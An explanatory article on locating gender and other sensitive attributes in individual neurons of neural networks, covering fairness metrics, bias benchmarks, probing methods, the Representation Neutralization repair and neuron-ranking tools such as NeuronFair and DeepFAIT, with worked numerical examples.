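# Tracing sensitive attributes such as gender to individual neurons, and what this shows about bias in neural networks

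## Neurons, sensitive attributes and measures of bias

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a census record, photograph or sentence, into a prediction by passing it through layers of simple numerical units called neurons. When the data describe people, the network often learns to represent facts about them that it was not trained to predict. For example, a network that estimates income from job and schooling may also separate men from women in its layers. Gender, race and age are sensitive attributes, which are properties that should not unfairly influence decisions about a person. Researchers have tried to trace such attributes to individual neurons. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, referred to male and female neurons in an income classifier, and Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language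 Models*, searched three language models for neurons behind social stereotypes.

The search has two practical aims, auditing and repair. An auditor who knows which neurons react to gender can look for inputs where those neurons change the model's decision, and Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a testing tool on this idea in *NeuronFair*. Switching off a few neurons to repair a large model takes far less computation than retraining it, but works only if those neurons produce the bias and do little else. Gamboa and colleagues warn that silencing them can also damage a model's general ability.

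### What a neuron is

The income classifier that Du and colleagues studied takes 98 numbers about a person and passes them through two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, followed by an output layer that gives the probability of a high income. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The result is the neuron's activation for that person.

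Suppose a toy neuron has two inputs, years of schooling with weight 0.5 and weekly working hours with weight 0.1, and a constant of −9. For someone with 12 years of schooling and a 40-hour week, the total is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, so the activation is 1. For someone with the same schooling and a 20-hour week, the total is −1, so the activation is 0. If the men in the data work longer hours on average, this neuron will be active more often for men, even though gender is not one of its inputs.

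Du and colleagues call the first layer the encoder. It produces the representation, here a list of 50 activations. The other two layers form the classification head, which turns the representation into a prediction. Researchers choose where the encoder ends, and in one experiment Du and colleagues counted only the last layer as the head.

In an image network, a neuron's weights cover a small patch of the picture. The network slides the same weights, called a filter, across the whole image to produce a grid of activations. Zheng and colleagues flatten these grids and treat each entry as a neuron, while other researchers count the whole filter as one unit. For photographs, Du and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image network, with its convolutional (filter) layers as the encoder and two ordinary layers on top as the classification head.

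Language models such as Llama are transformers. They cut a text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and keep a list of numbers for each token, the hidden state, which every layer updates. A layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which processes each token separately. The feed-forward block multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix of weights W₁, applies an activation function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to the original size. The neurons are the values in the middle:

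activation of neuron n = act(h W₁)ₙ

A neuron in a transformer has a separate activation at every token, so anyone describing what it responds to has to specify the token or average over many tokens.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and researchers who study bias usually compare two of these probabilities. Gamboa and colleagues, for instance, present a sentence with a blank before "are always too sensitive about things". If a model gives "women" a probability of 0.30 and "men" 0.20, the output gap is 0.10. Some methods, based on integrated gradients, divide this gap among the neurons.

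### Measures of bias and the datasets behind them

Bias, in this literature, is a measured difference in a model's outputs between groups. Its size, and sometimes its existence, depends on the measure.

Du and colleagues used three datasets that recur in work on classifiers. Adult contains census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Networks trained in the ordinary way underrate women on this task. MEPS comes from a survey of medical spending in the United States. The task is to predict whether someone makes heavy use of medical care, and the networks are biased against non-white people. CelebA holds more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Du and colleagues predict whether the hair is wavy, and the networks are biased against men.

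An invented income model, tested on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, will serve to explain the two fairness measures for classifiers.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Earn more than $50,000 | 300 | 100 |
| High earners whom the model predicts to be high earners | 240 | 60 |
| Other people whom the model predicts to be high earners | 70 | 45 |
| All predictions of high income | 310 | 105 |

The demographic parity ratio compares how often each group receives the favourable prediction. It divides the rate for the disadvantaged group by the rate for the advantaged one:

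0.105 / 0.310 = 0.34

The ideal ratio is 1. Du and colleagues measured 0.866 on MEPS for a network with ordinary training. Some researchers subtract the rates instead of dividing them, which makes the ideal 0 and gives the invented model a demographic parity gap of about 0.21.

Equalized odds takes the true outcome into account. It requires that the model find high earners equally often in both groups (the true positive rate) and mistake other people for high earners equally often (the false positive rate). The invented model finds 60% of high-earning women and 80% of high-earning men, and its false positive rates are 5% and 10%. Du and colleagues add the two differences:

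ΔEO = (0.60 − 0.80) + (0.05 − 0.10) = −0.25

The ideal score is 0, and their ordinary network scored −0.210 on MEPS. This version keeps the signs, so a shortfall in one rate can cancel an excess in the other, and a score of 0 does not guarantee that both rates match.

The two measures can give conflicting results. A perfect model would pick out exactly the 300 men and 100 women who earn more than $50,000. Its ΔEO would be 0, but its demographic parity ratio would be 0.33, slightly worse than that of the flawed model in the table.

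Bias tests for language models use stereotypes. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 58,492 multiple-choice questions on nine kinds of social bias. In one example, a girl and a boy stay after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the model is asked who is bad at maths. It can choose the girl, the boy, or some form of "unknown", which is correct unless the question gives more information. A second version adds facts that determine the answer. BBQ also asks who is good at maths, to distinguish a stereotype about girls from a general habit of naming the girl.

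For ambiguous questions the stereotype score is

s = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1]

Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions. It correctly chooses "unknown" 60 times and names a person 40 times, and 30 of those 40 answers fit the stereotype. The bracket equals 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, and s = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. A score of 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype, and −1 that every answer contradicts it. When the context settles the question, the formula drops the accuracy factor. Gamboa and colleagues measured a score of 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ambiguous questions in a multilingual version of BBQ. Parrish and colleagues caution that a score near 0 does not prove a model unbiased, since it means only that answers leaned neither way overall on a small set of question templates.

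CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure bias using the probabilities a model assigns to text rather than the answers it gives. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) collected 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the words naming a group. In one pair, a discovery comes as a surprise from a female astrophysicist in one sentence and from a male one in the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, and the ideal is 50%. The calculation covers only the words that the two sentences share, so that a sentence doesn't score higher merely because the word for its group is more common. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored 60.5%. StereoSet, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion. Each item has a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a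 meaningless option. For example, "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" can be completed with "soft", "determined" or "fish". The ideal stereotype score is again 50, but a model that chose at random would also reach it, so Nadeem and colleagues also report how often the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one.

A model's probabilities can change without changing its answer. If "the girl" falls from 70% to 55% while "unknown" rises from 20% to 35%, the model still answers "the girl", and its BBQ score does not change. A neuron that matters for an output gap may therefore have little effect on the BBQ score. Gamboa and colleagues guard against this by finding neurons with CrowS-Pairs and testing them on BBQ.

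### Encoded, used, unfair

Suppose someone can read gender from the internal activations of a model that predicts income. Does gender also affect the predictions, and if so, is the effect unfair?

A network encodes an attribute if the attribute can be read from its hidden values, or activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the attribute from those activations. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict gender from networks for the Adult task and reached an AUROC of 0.93, so gender was plainly encoded. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a probe's success also depends on the people in the test data, and a probe may learn patterns of its own.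 *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) repeats a warning by the computer scientist Yonatan Belinkov that probing needs baselines and control tasks for this reason.

A network uses gender if changing its information about gender changes its output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used grammatical properties to show that a network can encode information without using it. A probe on BERT could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. To erase this information, they trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the directions it relied on (weighted combinations of neurons) from the representation, and repeated this until no such classifier could beat guessing. BERT's accuracy at predicting words barely changed, from 94.00% to 94.21%, so it did not need the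 information at that point in the network. Erasing detailed parts of speech, by contrast, cut accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%. Any large deletion might reduce accuracy, so they also erased the same number of random directions. That left accuracy at 56.47%, so much of the damage came from losing the part-of-speech information.

Zheng and colleagues test the income model more directly by changing the gender in a record, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the prediction changes. If it does, the model uses gender. If not, the model may still use gender indirectly, through working hours or occupation, which the test doesn't change. To test the neuron itself, researchers use ablation, which means switching the neuron off, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measuring what happens to the output. This shows whether the neuron matters, but not whether it matters because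 of gender, since the same neuron may carry other information.

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) found a similar separation for demographic identity when the language model Mistral-7B answered survey questions as a member of a given group. In parts of the model, the arrangement of groups resembled the differences between their real survey answers, with a rank correlation of up to 0.63. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2% of their average error. The experiments that changed activations covered only this model, so the result may not hold for others.

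Showing that a model uses gender does not settle whether that use is unfair. There is good reason for a medical model to use sex when estimating breast cancer risk. Income prediction is harder to judge, because the two fairness measures set different requirements for the model. Parikh and colleagues explain why. If the representation has the same distribution for men and women, then so does anything the classification head computes from it, which ensures demographic parity. But if the groups' true outcome rates differ, equal prediction rates lead to errors, and the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their true rates.

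In the invented example, those true rates are 30% and 10%, so the error rates must sum to at least 20%. The most accurate way to reach parity with 200 favourable predictions per group would miss 100 high-earning men and wrongly label 100 women as high earners. The demographic parity ratio would be 1, but the true positive rate would be 67% for men and 100% for women.

The same thing happened on the Adult dataset. Parikh and colleagues enlarged the difference between men and women by deleting half of the high-income records in the group that had fewer of them. They then removed most of the gender information from the representation, and the probe's score for predicting gender fell from 0.93 to 0.58. The demographic parity gap fell from 0.40 to 0.04, but the equalized odds gap rose from 0.28 to 0.40 and the income AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.79. When they instead matched the representations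 of men and women separately among high earners and among everyone else, the equalized odds gap fell to 0.08 and the income AUROC was 0.86, though a probe could still predict gender with a score of 0.62.

Equalized odds also has a weakness, because it treats the recorded outcomes as correct. If women in the data earned less for the same work, a model can satisfy equalized odds by matching those records perfectly, and so reproduce the injustice. In experiments by Parikh and colleagues, every network with ordinary training encoded more demographic information than it needed for accurate prediction. They see this excess as a real risk, because a model may use group membership as a shortcut.

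## Male and female neurons and the labels they go with

Du and colleagues report that male neurons in their income classifier correlate positively with the desirable label, a high income, and female neurons with the undesirable one. They don't list or count these neurons. Their evidence is a plot of the representation and a comparison of two linear models, and both combine all 50 neurons in the first hidden layer.

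For the plot, they took the activations for 500 people from the Adult training data. They compressed each person's 50 values into two coordinates with kernel principal component analysis, a technique for reducing the number of dimensions in data. Men landed mostly in the lower left and women in the upper right. The layer therefore separates men from women, but the plot doesn't show whether five neurons are responsible or all 50.

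### Two linear models and one cosine

The linear models put a number on the link between gender and income. Du and colleagues trained a probe to predict gender from the representation z by giving each neuron a weight, multiplying it by the activation and adding up the results. They then trained a linear model of the same form to imitate the classification head, so that it reproduced the network's income decisions from z. This gives two lists of 50 weights, g for "male" and w for "high income", and they compared the lists by cosine similarity:

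cos(g, w) = (g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + … + g₅₀w₅₀) / (‖g‖ ‖w‖)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the list, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The cosine is 1 if the lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine was 0.272 in the ordinary network and 0.075 after a repair to the head.

Both cosines are small, corresponding to angles of about 74 and 86 degrees. Two random directions in 50 dimensions typically have a cosine about 0.14 away from zero, and roughly one random pair in twenty has a cosine more than 0.272 away. The ordinary network is therefore near the edge of what chance could produce, though this comparison is crude because trained weights are not random draws. The drop after the repair is better evidence of a real link. Strictly, the cosines describe a linear approximation of the head, which is a two-layer network.

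The statement about female neurons follows from the one about male neurons. With two groups and two labels, the weights for "female" are the weights for "male" with the signs reversed, and the weights for low and high income are related in the same way. Reversing the signs of both the gender and income weights doesn't change the cosine between them.

A toy layer with three neurons shows what the number contains.

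| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender weight (positive = male) | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Income weight (positive = high) | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.40, the two lists have lengths of 0.99 and 0.95, and the cosine is about 0.42. From the full table, a reader could call neuron 1 a male neuron that goes with high income, since it contributes two thirds of the total, and neuron 3 a female neuron that goes with low income. But products of 0.60, 0.10 and −0.30 also add up to 0.40, and the neuron with the negative product would not fit the pattern. Du and colleagues give the cosine for the whole lists but not the 50 products, so readers can't tell how many of their neurons fit the pattern.

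### The same cosine with different neurons

Suppose we replace the first two toy neurons with mixtures of them and keep the third:

u₁ = 0.6 z₁ + 0.8 z₂
u₂ = −0.8 z₁ + 0.6 z₂
u₃ = z₃

This is a rotation, which turns the axes of the representation without changing distances or angles, so it loses no information. Both linear models can make exactly the same predictions from the new units if their weights rotate too.

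| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender weight | 0.62 | −0.66 | −0.4 |
| Income weight | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.1 |
| Product | 0.558 | −0.198 | 0.04 |

The products still add up to 0.40 and the cosine is still 0.42, but unit 2 is now strongly female and goes with high income, the opposite of what one would expect from the published sentence. Another rotation lines up the first axis with the gender weights, which become (0.99, 0, 0), so a single "male neuron" accounts for the entire 0.40.

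If R is a rotation matrix, then RᵀR is the identity, so (Rg)·(Rw) = gᵀRᵀRw = g·w. Lengths stay the same for the same reason. The cosine between g and w is therefore the same for every choice of axes, so it cannot be used to single out any particular set of units.

Each of the 50 units in the income classifier replaces negative totals with zero, whereas a rotated unit can be negative. This makes the network's own axes special and is a good reason to examine individual neurons. But the cosine ignores this property, so it still doesn't measure anything specific to individual neurons. It compares two directions, and a direction can encode gender even where no single neuron does.

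The cosine also depends on how each neuron is scaled. Doubling neuron 1's activation and halving the head's weights on it leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Both linear models would also halve their weight on that neuron, provided their training did not penalise large weights. In the toy layer, this lowers the cosine from 0.42 to 0.35. Two networks whose predictions match for every applicant can therefore have different cosines, so comparing 0.272 with a value from another network would mean little. Comparing the cosine before and after the repair is safer, because the repair did not change the activations.

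### Unequal rates in the data

Du and colleagues trace the correlation to the data, in which income labels are unevenly distributed between the sexes. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) reports that 30% of men and 11% of women in the Adult dataset have a high income. *FAHT* (2019), a paper on fair decision trees, gives the exact difference as 19.45 percentage points. Men also outnumber women in the dataset, 32,650 to 16,192, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021).

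A neuron that was active for everyone who actually earns more than $50,000, and for nobody else, would respond to income alone. It would still be active for 30% of men and 11% of women, and about 85% of the people who activate it would be men. A selectivity score, which compares a neuron's activity between groups, would therefore mark it as male.

The same rates can give the two linear models a positive cosine in a perfectly accurate network. Suppose the activations were uncorrelated with each other and equally variable. The cosine between two least-squares probes would then equal the correlation between their predictions. If both probes were perfect, that would be the correlation between being a man and having a high income in the data:

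(0.30 − 0.11) × √(0.67 × 0.33) / √(0.24 × 0.76) ≈ 0.21

The numbers under the roots are the shares of men, women, high earners and other people. A network that makes no errors has an equalized odds score of 0, and its cosine would be 0.21 in this idealised layer. Real activations are correlated, so the difference between 0.272 and 0.21 doesn't measure bias. We should expect an unbiased network to have a cosine of 0 only if we measure bias by demographic parity.

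Trained models usually predict a larger difference between men and women than the data contain. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, found that women in the Adult dataset have high incomes at 0.36 times the rate of men. They trained a logistic regression, a decision tree, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, and the ratio of predicted rates was lower than 0.36 for all four. Requiring a yes-or-no prediction can be enough to widen the gap. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women with a certain kind of record earn more than $50,000, the most accurate rule predicts a high income for all of these men and none of these women.

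Du and colleagues also report differences between men and women with the same true label, using a model they had trained to exaggerate its bias. Among high earners, the average predicted probability of a high income was 0.078 higher for men than for women. Among low earners, the average predicted probability of a low income was 0.113 higher for women. Unequal base rates can produce such differences, so they don't prove that anything else is involved. If a record is equally typical of high and low earners of either sex, the best estimate of the chance of a high income is the group's rate, 30% for a man and 11% for a woman. High-earning women with ambiguous records then get lower scores than high-earning men with similar ones, and the statistical explanation doesn't make this fair to them.

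Deleting the gender column does not solve the problem. When Besse and colleagues removed it, the accuracy and the ratio of three of their models hardly changed, and training on equal numbers of men and women made little difference. Changing the gender in each record detected no discrimination, although the overall rates for men and women remained far apart. Other columns also carry information about gender. Le Quy and colleagues found about seven times as many men as women among people who work more than 40 hours a week, and at least five times as many among highly educated high earners. This is partly because men outnumber women two to one in the data, but the remaining difference is enough to make a neuron that reacts to working hours look like a male neuron.

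The cosine between gender and income weights probably also depends on the income threshold, since the weights for "high income" depend on where high income begins. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the dataset from the original census records and found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall in 1994 but the 89th among women. With so few women above the threshold, a model can be right about most of them by predicting a low income. A logistic regression was correct for 92.7% of women and 85% of people overall. When Ding and colleagues varied the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000, the size of the fairness violations changed substantially.

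On CelebA's wavy-hair task, men, not women, are the disadvantaged group. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports that women are 82% of the people in images with that label. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) clusters the dataset's labels, and wavy hair falls in the same group as lipstick, heavy makeup and earrings. Du and colleagues computed their cosine only for Adult, but if the base rates explain it, the female direction should go with the favourable label on this task.

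In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the role of the base rates by changing them. For each photograph, they mapped the regions that most influenced a network's prediction of an attribute such as wavy hair, and those that most influenced its prediction of the dataset's label "Male". They scored the overlap between the two maps from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average score was 0.65 for wavy hair, 0.72 for blond hair and 0.94 for lipstick. They then trained new networks on subsets of the photographs in which the correlation between the hair label and "Male" ranged from −0.5 to −0.1.

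For wavy hair, the overlap fell as the correlation in the training data weakened, with a rank correlation of 0.785 between the two. For blond hair, the rank correlation was 0.007, so changing the base rate made no visible difference. Serianni and colleagues suspect that a feature the dataset doesn't label links blond hair to gender. Their maps show only which areas of an image the network uses, and two predictions can draw on different details of the same area. Even so, the experiment gives good support to the base-rate explanation on the task Du and colleagues used, and shows that it fails on a closely related one.

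### Repairing the head and leaving the neurons alone

Du and colleagues reasoned that they might be able to break the link between gender and income by changing the head rather than the encoder. In their method, Representation Neutralization for Fairness, they start with an ordinary trained network, freeze the encoder's weights, and retrain only the head.

For retraining, the method pairs a high-earning man with a high-earning woman from the same batch of training data and averages their representations, neuron by neuron. It does the same for men and women with lower incomes. In a toy layer where neuron A encodes income and neuron B encodes gender, the high-earning man might have activations (3, 2) and the woman (3, 0), which average to (3, 1). If the lower-earning man and woman have (1, 2) and (1, 0), their average is (1, 1). Neuron A still differs between the two income groups, while neuron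 B is always 1 and no longer helps to predict income.

The target for each pair is also an average of the probabilities that the original network gave the two people. Before averaging, the method softens these probabilities by dividing the network's output scores by a number called the temperature. For example, if the scores for two labels are 2 and 0, the favoured label has a probability of 0.88 without softening and 0.73 with a temperature of 2. Softening discourages overconfident predictions for either group.

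Averaging alone may not stop the head from relying on neuron B. Because neuron B is constant in the averaged data, the head could keep a large weight on it and cancel the effect with its constant term. The weight would matter again for individual people, whose neuron B is 2 or 0. Du and colleagues therefore also mix the pair in unequal proportions, such as 90% man and 10% woman, which gives (3, 1.8) in the toy layer. They add a smoothing penalty if the head's prediction for this mixture differs from its prediction for the equal one. The simplest way for the head to avoid the penalty is to stop relying on neuron B.

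The most detailed results come from MEPS, the medical dataset, where the pairs differ in race. Du and colleagues guessed each person's group from the confidence of the bias-exaggerating model instead of using the recorded race. For example, among actual heavy users of medical care, they put those with confident predictions in the advantaged group and the rest in the disadvantaged one.

| Network on MEPS | Accuracy | Parity ratio | ΔEO |
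|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.862 | 0.866 | −0.210 |
| Head retrained (two layers) | 0.839 | 0.964 | −0.099 |
| Only the last layer retrained | 0.837 | 0.971 | −0.076 |
| Head retrained on an encoder already trained for equalized odds | 0.834 | 0.980 | −0.049 |

The parity ratio rose most of the way to its ideal of 1, and the equalized odds score roughly halved. One of the paper's tables lists the ratio as 0.936 instead of 0.964, presumably by mistake, since the accuracy and ΔEO beside it are the same. The drop in accuracy amounts to about 73 more mistakes among the 3,168 people in the test set.

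Part of the gain depended little on identifying the right groups. When Du and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, ΔEO still improved to −0.163, about two fifths of the full improvement, and accuracy fell only to 0.856. They attribute this improvement to the many random pairs that contain people of different races.

The last-layer experiment is the most informative about neurons. In the MEPS network, both hidden layers, with all 100 of their neurons, stayed frozen. Each neuron had the same activation for each person before and after the repair, yet the bias fell by both measures. On CelebA, retraining only the last layer gave a parity ratio of 0.966, compared with 0.836 for retraining both layers of the head, but accuracy was lower (0.641 against 0.668).

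A score computed only from a neuron's activations therefore cannot measure how much that neuron contributes to bias. Such a score would be the same for the biased network and the repaired one, because the repair changed only the weights applied to the activations. A neuron's contribution depends on those weights too. The drop in the Adult cosine from 0.272 to 0.075 also came from a change in weights. The encoder was frozen, so the activations that the gender probe learned from stayed the same, and only the income weights shifted.

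The frozen layers still encode the sensitive attribute, so training a new head on them in the ordinary way could bring the bias back. As the last row of the table shows, combining a fairer encoder with a retrained head worked better than retraining the head alone. Du and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which trains the encoder to make the attribute harder for a second classifier to predict. This reduced bias but lowered accuracy more, probably because it removed information that the income task needed.

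### Ranking neurons by probe weights

If a single cosine can't identify male neurons, one could look at the weights behind it. Du and colleagues suggest that the gender probe's weights measure how biased each dimension of the representation is. Researchers had already ranked neurons in language models this way. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) proposed training a linear probe for a grammatical property and ranking neurons by the size of their weights. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) added a penalty that lets the probe give weight to both single neurons and groups of related neurons, and found some properties spread over many neurons and others concentrated in a few.

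A large weight, however, need not mean that a neuron carries the property. Suppose gender and income are independent, neuron 1 equals gender plus some unrelated noise, neuron 2 equals income plus the same noise, and neuron 3 contains only the noise. The best gender probe subtracts neuron 3 from neuron 1, with weights (1, 0, −1), and the best income probe has weights (0, 1, −1). Neuron 3 gets one of the two largest weights in both lists although it carries neither gender nor income, and the cosine between the lists is 0.5. By the reasoning of the previous sections, this layer would count as linking men to high incomes more strongly than the Adult network did.

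Neuroscientists know the problem from brain decoding, where they train linear classifiers on recordings of brain activity. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, note that the resulting weights are hard to interpret, partly because the signals are highly correlated. One remedy, due to Haufe and colleagues and set out in *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, converts the weights W into activation patterns A:

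A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

Σₓ contains the covariances between the signals, and Σₛ is the variance of the probe's output. If gender, income and noise all have a variance of 1, the formula turns the gender weights (1, 0, −1) into (1, 0, 0) and the income weights into (0, 1, 0). Neuron 3 now has a value of 0 in both, and the cosine becomes 0, as it should be.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested rankings of this kind on two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R. They used nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender, and three layers of 768 neurons each, which gave 156 combinations per model. They compared a ranking by linear probe weights with one from a Gaussian probe, which assumes bell-shaped activations and adds the most helpful neuron at each step. They also proposed Probeless, a method that needs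 no training. For gender, for example, it averages each neuron's activation over masculine words and over feminine words, then ranks neurons by the difference between the two averages.

Researchers usually judge a ranking of neurons by giving the top ones to the same probe that chose them and reporting its accuracy. That accuracy depends on both how good the ranking is and how good the probe is. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by testing each probe with every ranking, including random and reversed ones. In almost half of the combinations, top neurons beat random ones and random ones beat the bottom of the ranking, whichever probe they used. In the others, one probe with a random or reversed ranking outperformed the other probe with its own best neurons. They also trained the probes on random labels and found that the Gaussian probe owed some of its success to memorising individual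 words.

Their other criticism is that a probe finds encoded information whether or not the model uses it. To test for use, they moved the activations of the top neurons from their average for one gender towards, and usually past, their average for the other. The highest-ranked neurons got the largest steps. They counted a success when the model predicted the same word in the other gender's form, such as *bonita* instead of *bonito* in Spanish. In layer 2 of M-BERT, changing the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender succeeded in 37% of cases. The linear ranking reached 29% with 50 neurons, and the Gaussian ranking reached 25% with 80. Probeless also did better in most other M-BERT settings, although it had done worse in the probing tests.

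After the Probeless intervention, the model got 49% of the words wrong. This includes 12% that were wrong in some way other than a switched gender, so the neurons evidently did more than mark gender. The test also somewhat favours Probeless, because it shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between the two averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference. Antverg and Belinkov found a similar circularity in the probing tests. It makes the size of Probeless's advantage uncertain, but it does not undermine the finding that good probe accuracy and effect on the output do not always go together.

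Setting the same 50 neurons to zero caused an error rate of only 1% and never switched the gender. In most combinations, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, without changing the output. An experimenter who only zeroed neurons would have concluded that the top gender neurons hardly mattered.

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) followed up by comparing six ranking methods in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, and confirmed that probe accuracy is a weak test of a ranking. Classifiers that used 100 randomly chosen BERT neurons identified parts of speech with an accuracy of 0.92, while those that used the top-ranked neurons reached 0.95 to 0.98. They proposed judging a method by how much its top neurons overlap with those of the other methods. This overlap depends heavily on the penalty that a probe puts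 on its weights. With a ridge penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, the probe shared at most 29% of its top neurons with any other method. With an elastic-net penalty, which also pushes small weights to zero, it shared up to 66% with Probeless. Random selections overlapped with the methods by less than 3%.

An overlap of 66% between two such different procedures suggests that both detect a real property of the layer. Fan and colleagues concede that a consensus can mislead, since several similar methods can outvote a better one that finds different neurons. All six methods work from a concept and the activations, without using the model's output, so even if they all agreed on a set of gender neurons, the model might not use those neurons to make its decisions.

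## Finding neurons that respond differently to different groups

Probeless, which ranks neurons by the difference between two averages, belongs to a family of selectivity scores. To compute such a score, researchers feed a network inputs that differ in gender or another attribute, record how each neuron activates and compare the groups with a formula. They then rank the neurons by the result. Researchers can compute most of these scores without a probe or the network's output. The scores differ in their inputs and formulas, and both affect which neurons are labeled "gender neurons".

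### Changing one column in a census record

Zheng and colleagues built NeuronFair to find records for which a model's prediction changes with the person's gender. For each record x they made a copy x′ that differs only in gender, ran both through the network, and computed an activation difference for every neuron:

z = (1/N) Σ |f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)|

Here f is the neuron's activation and N is the number of pairs. If changing the gender column raises the activation from 1.0 to 1.6 for one person and lowers it from 2.0 to 1.6 for another, the absolute differences are 0.6 and 0.4, and z is 0.5. Because the formula uses absolute values, a neuron whose activation rises for some people and falls for others can score as high as one whose activation always rises.

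A simple comparison of men and women can pick out a neuron that reacts only to working hours. With matched pairs, that neuron gets a z of 0, because both copies have the same hours. But like the prediction test on the same pairs, the score misses indirect information about gender.

To decide which neurons count as biased, Zheng and colleagues use the tanh function to convert z into a score between 0 and 1. They plot the share of a layer's neurons that score above each possible threshold. The area under this curve measures how strongly the layer reacts, and they choose the layer with the largest area. They set the threshold at the value that equals the share of neurons above it. In the first hidden layer of their Adult network, this value is 0.33, and 21 of the 64 neurons lie above it. In the second layer, which had the largest area, 24 of 32 neurons qualified, so the threshold there must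 be about 0.75. A neuron with a score of 0.5 would therefore count as biased in the first layer but not in the second.

The score depends on how a neuron is scaled, as does the cosine between gender and income weights. Rescaling a first-layer neuron so that its z rises from 0.3 to 0.6 raises its score from 0.29 to 0.54, well above the threshold, without changing any prediction.

There is some evidence that the layer's reaction is associated with discrimination. Zheng and colleagues retrained their networks on discriminatory records found by five tools. Ranking the resulting versions by area gave the same order as ranking them by the share of random records whose prediction changed with the attribute. For gender in Adult, the area fell from 0.75 to 0.09 in the best version, and the share of changed predictions fell from 2.88% to 0.19%. The order does not hold across attributes. One version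 retrained for age had an area of 0.11, and 3.30% of its predictions changed with age. A version retrained for gender had a larger area, 0.15, but only 0.45% of its predictions changed with gender.

The evidence for individual neurons is weaker. Two rival tools search for discriminatory records without using the biased neurons. The records they found strongly activated 15 and 18 of the 24 biased neurons, while records that caused no discrimination activated none. Zheng and colleagues also mention that zeroing the strongly reacting neurons reduced discrimination, but they give no figures. Zeroing most of a layer could have this effect just by making the model's predictions more uniform, since a model that predicts the same income for everyone never changes its prediction with gender.

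### Nearly every neuron passes

Unlike a table, a photograph has no gender column to change, so *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses CycleGAN, a generative network that redraws a face as the other gender while trying to preserve everything else. The paper's tool, DeepFAIT, records how much each neuron's activation changes between the two versions. It then tests whether these changes differ in size between pairs for which the network's prediction changed and pairs for which it stayed the same.

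The test is the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all N changes from smallest to largest. If the two sets contain n₀ and n₁ pairs, with rank sums R₀ and R₁, the score is

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × (R₀²/n₀ + R₁²/n₁) − 3(N + 1)

In an example with six pairs, the three with an unchanged prediction have ranks 1, 2 and 4, and the three with a changed prediction have ranks 3, 5 and 6. The rank sums are 7 and 14, which gives an H of 2.33. Zhang and colleagues call a neuron fairness-related if its H is significant at the 5% level, which requires a value above 3.84, so this neuron would not qualify. With 60 pairs and the same degree of separation, H would be about 27 and the neuron would qualify.

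Sample size matters this much because, for two sets, the formula simplifies to

H = 12 n₀n₁(A − ½)² / (N + 1)

where A is the chance that a random pair with a changed prediction shows a larger activation change than a random pair without one. With 10,000 pairs in each set, an A of 0.508 is enough to pass. Such a neuron is almost useless for telling the two sets apart.

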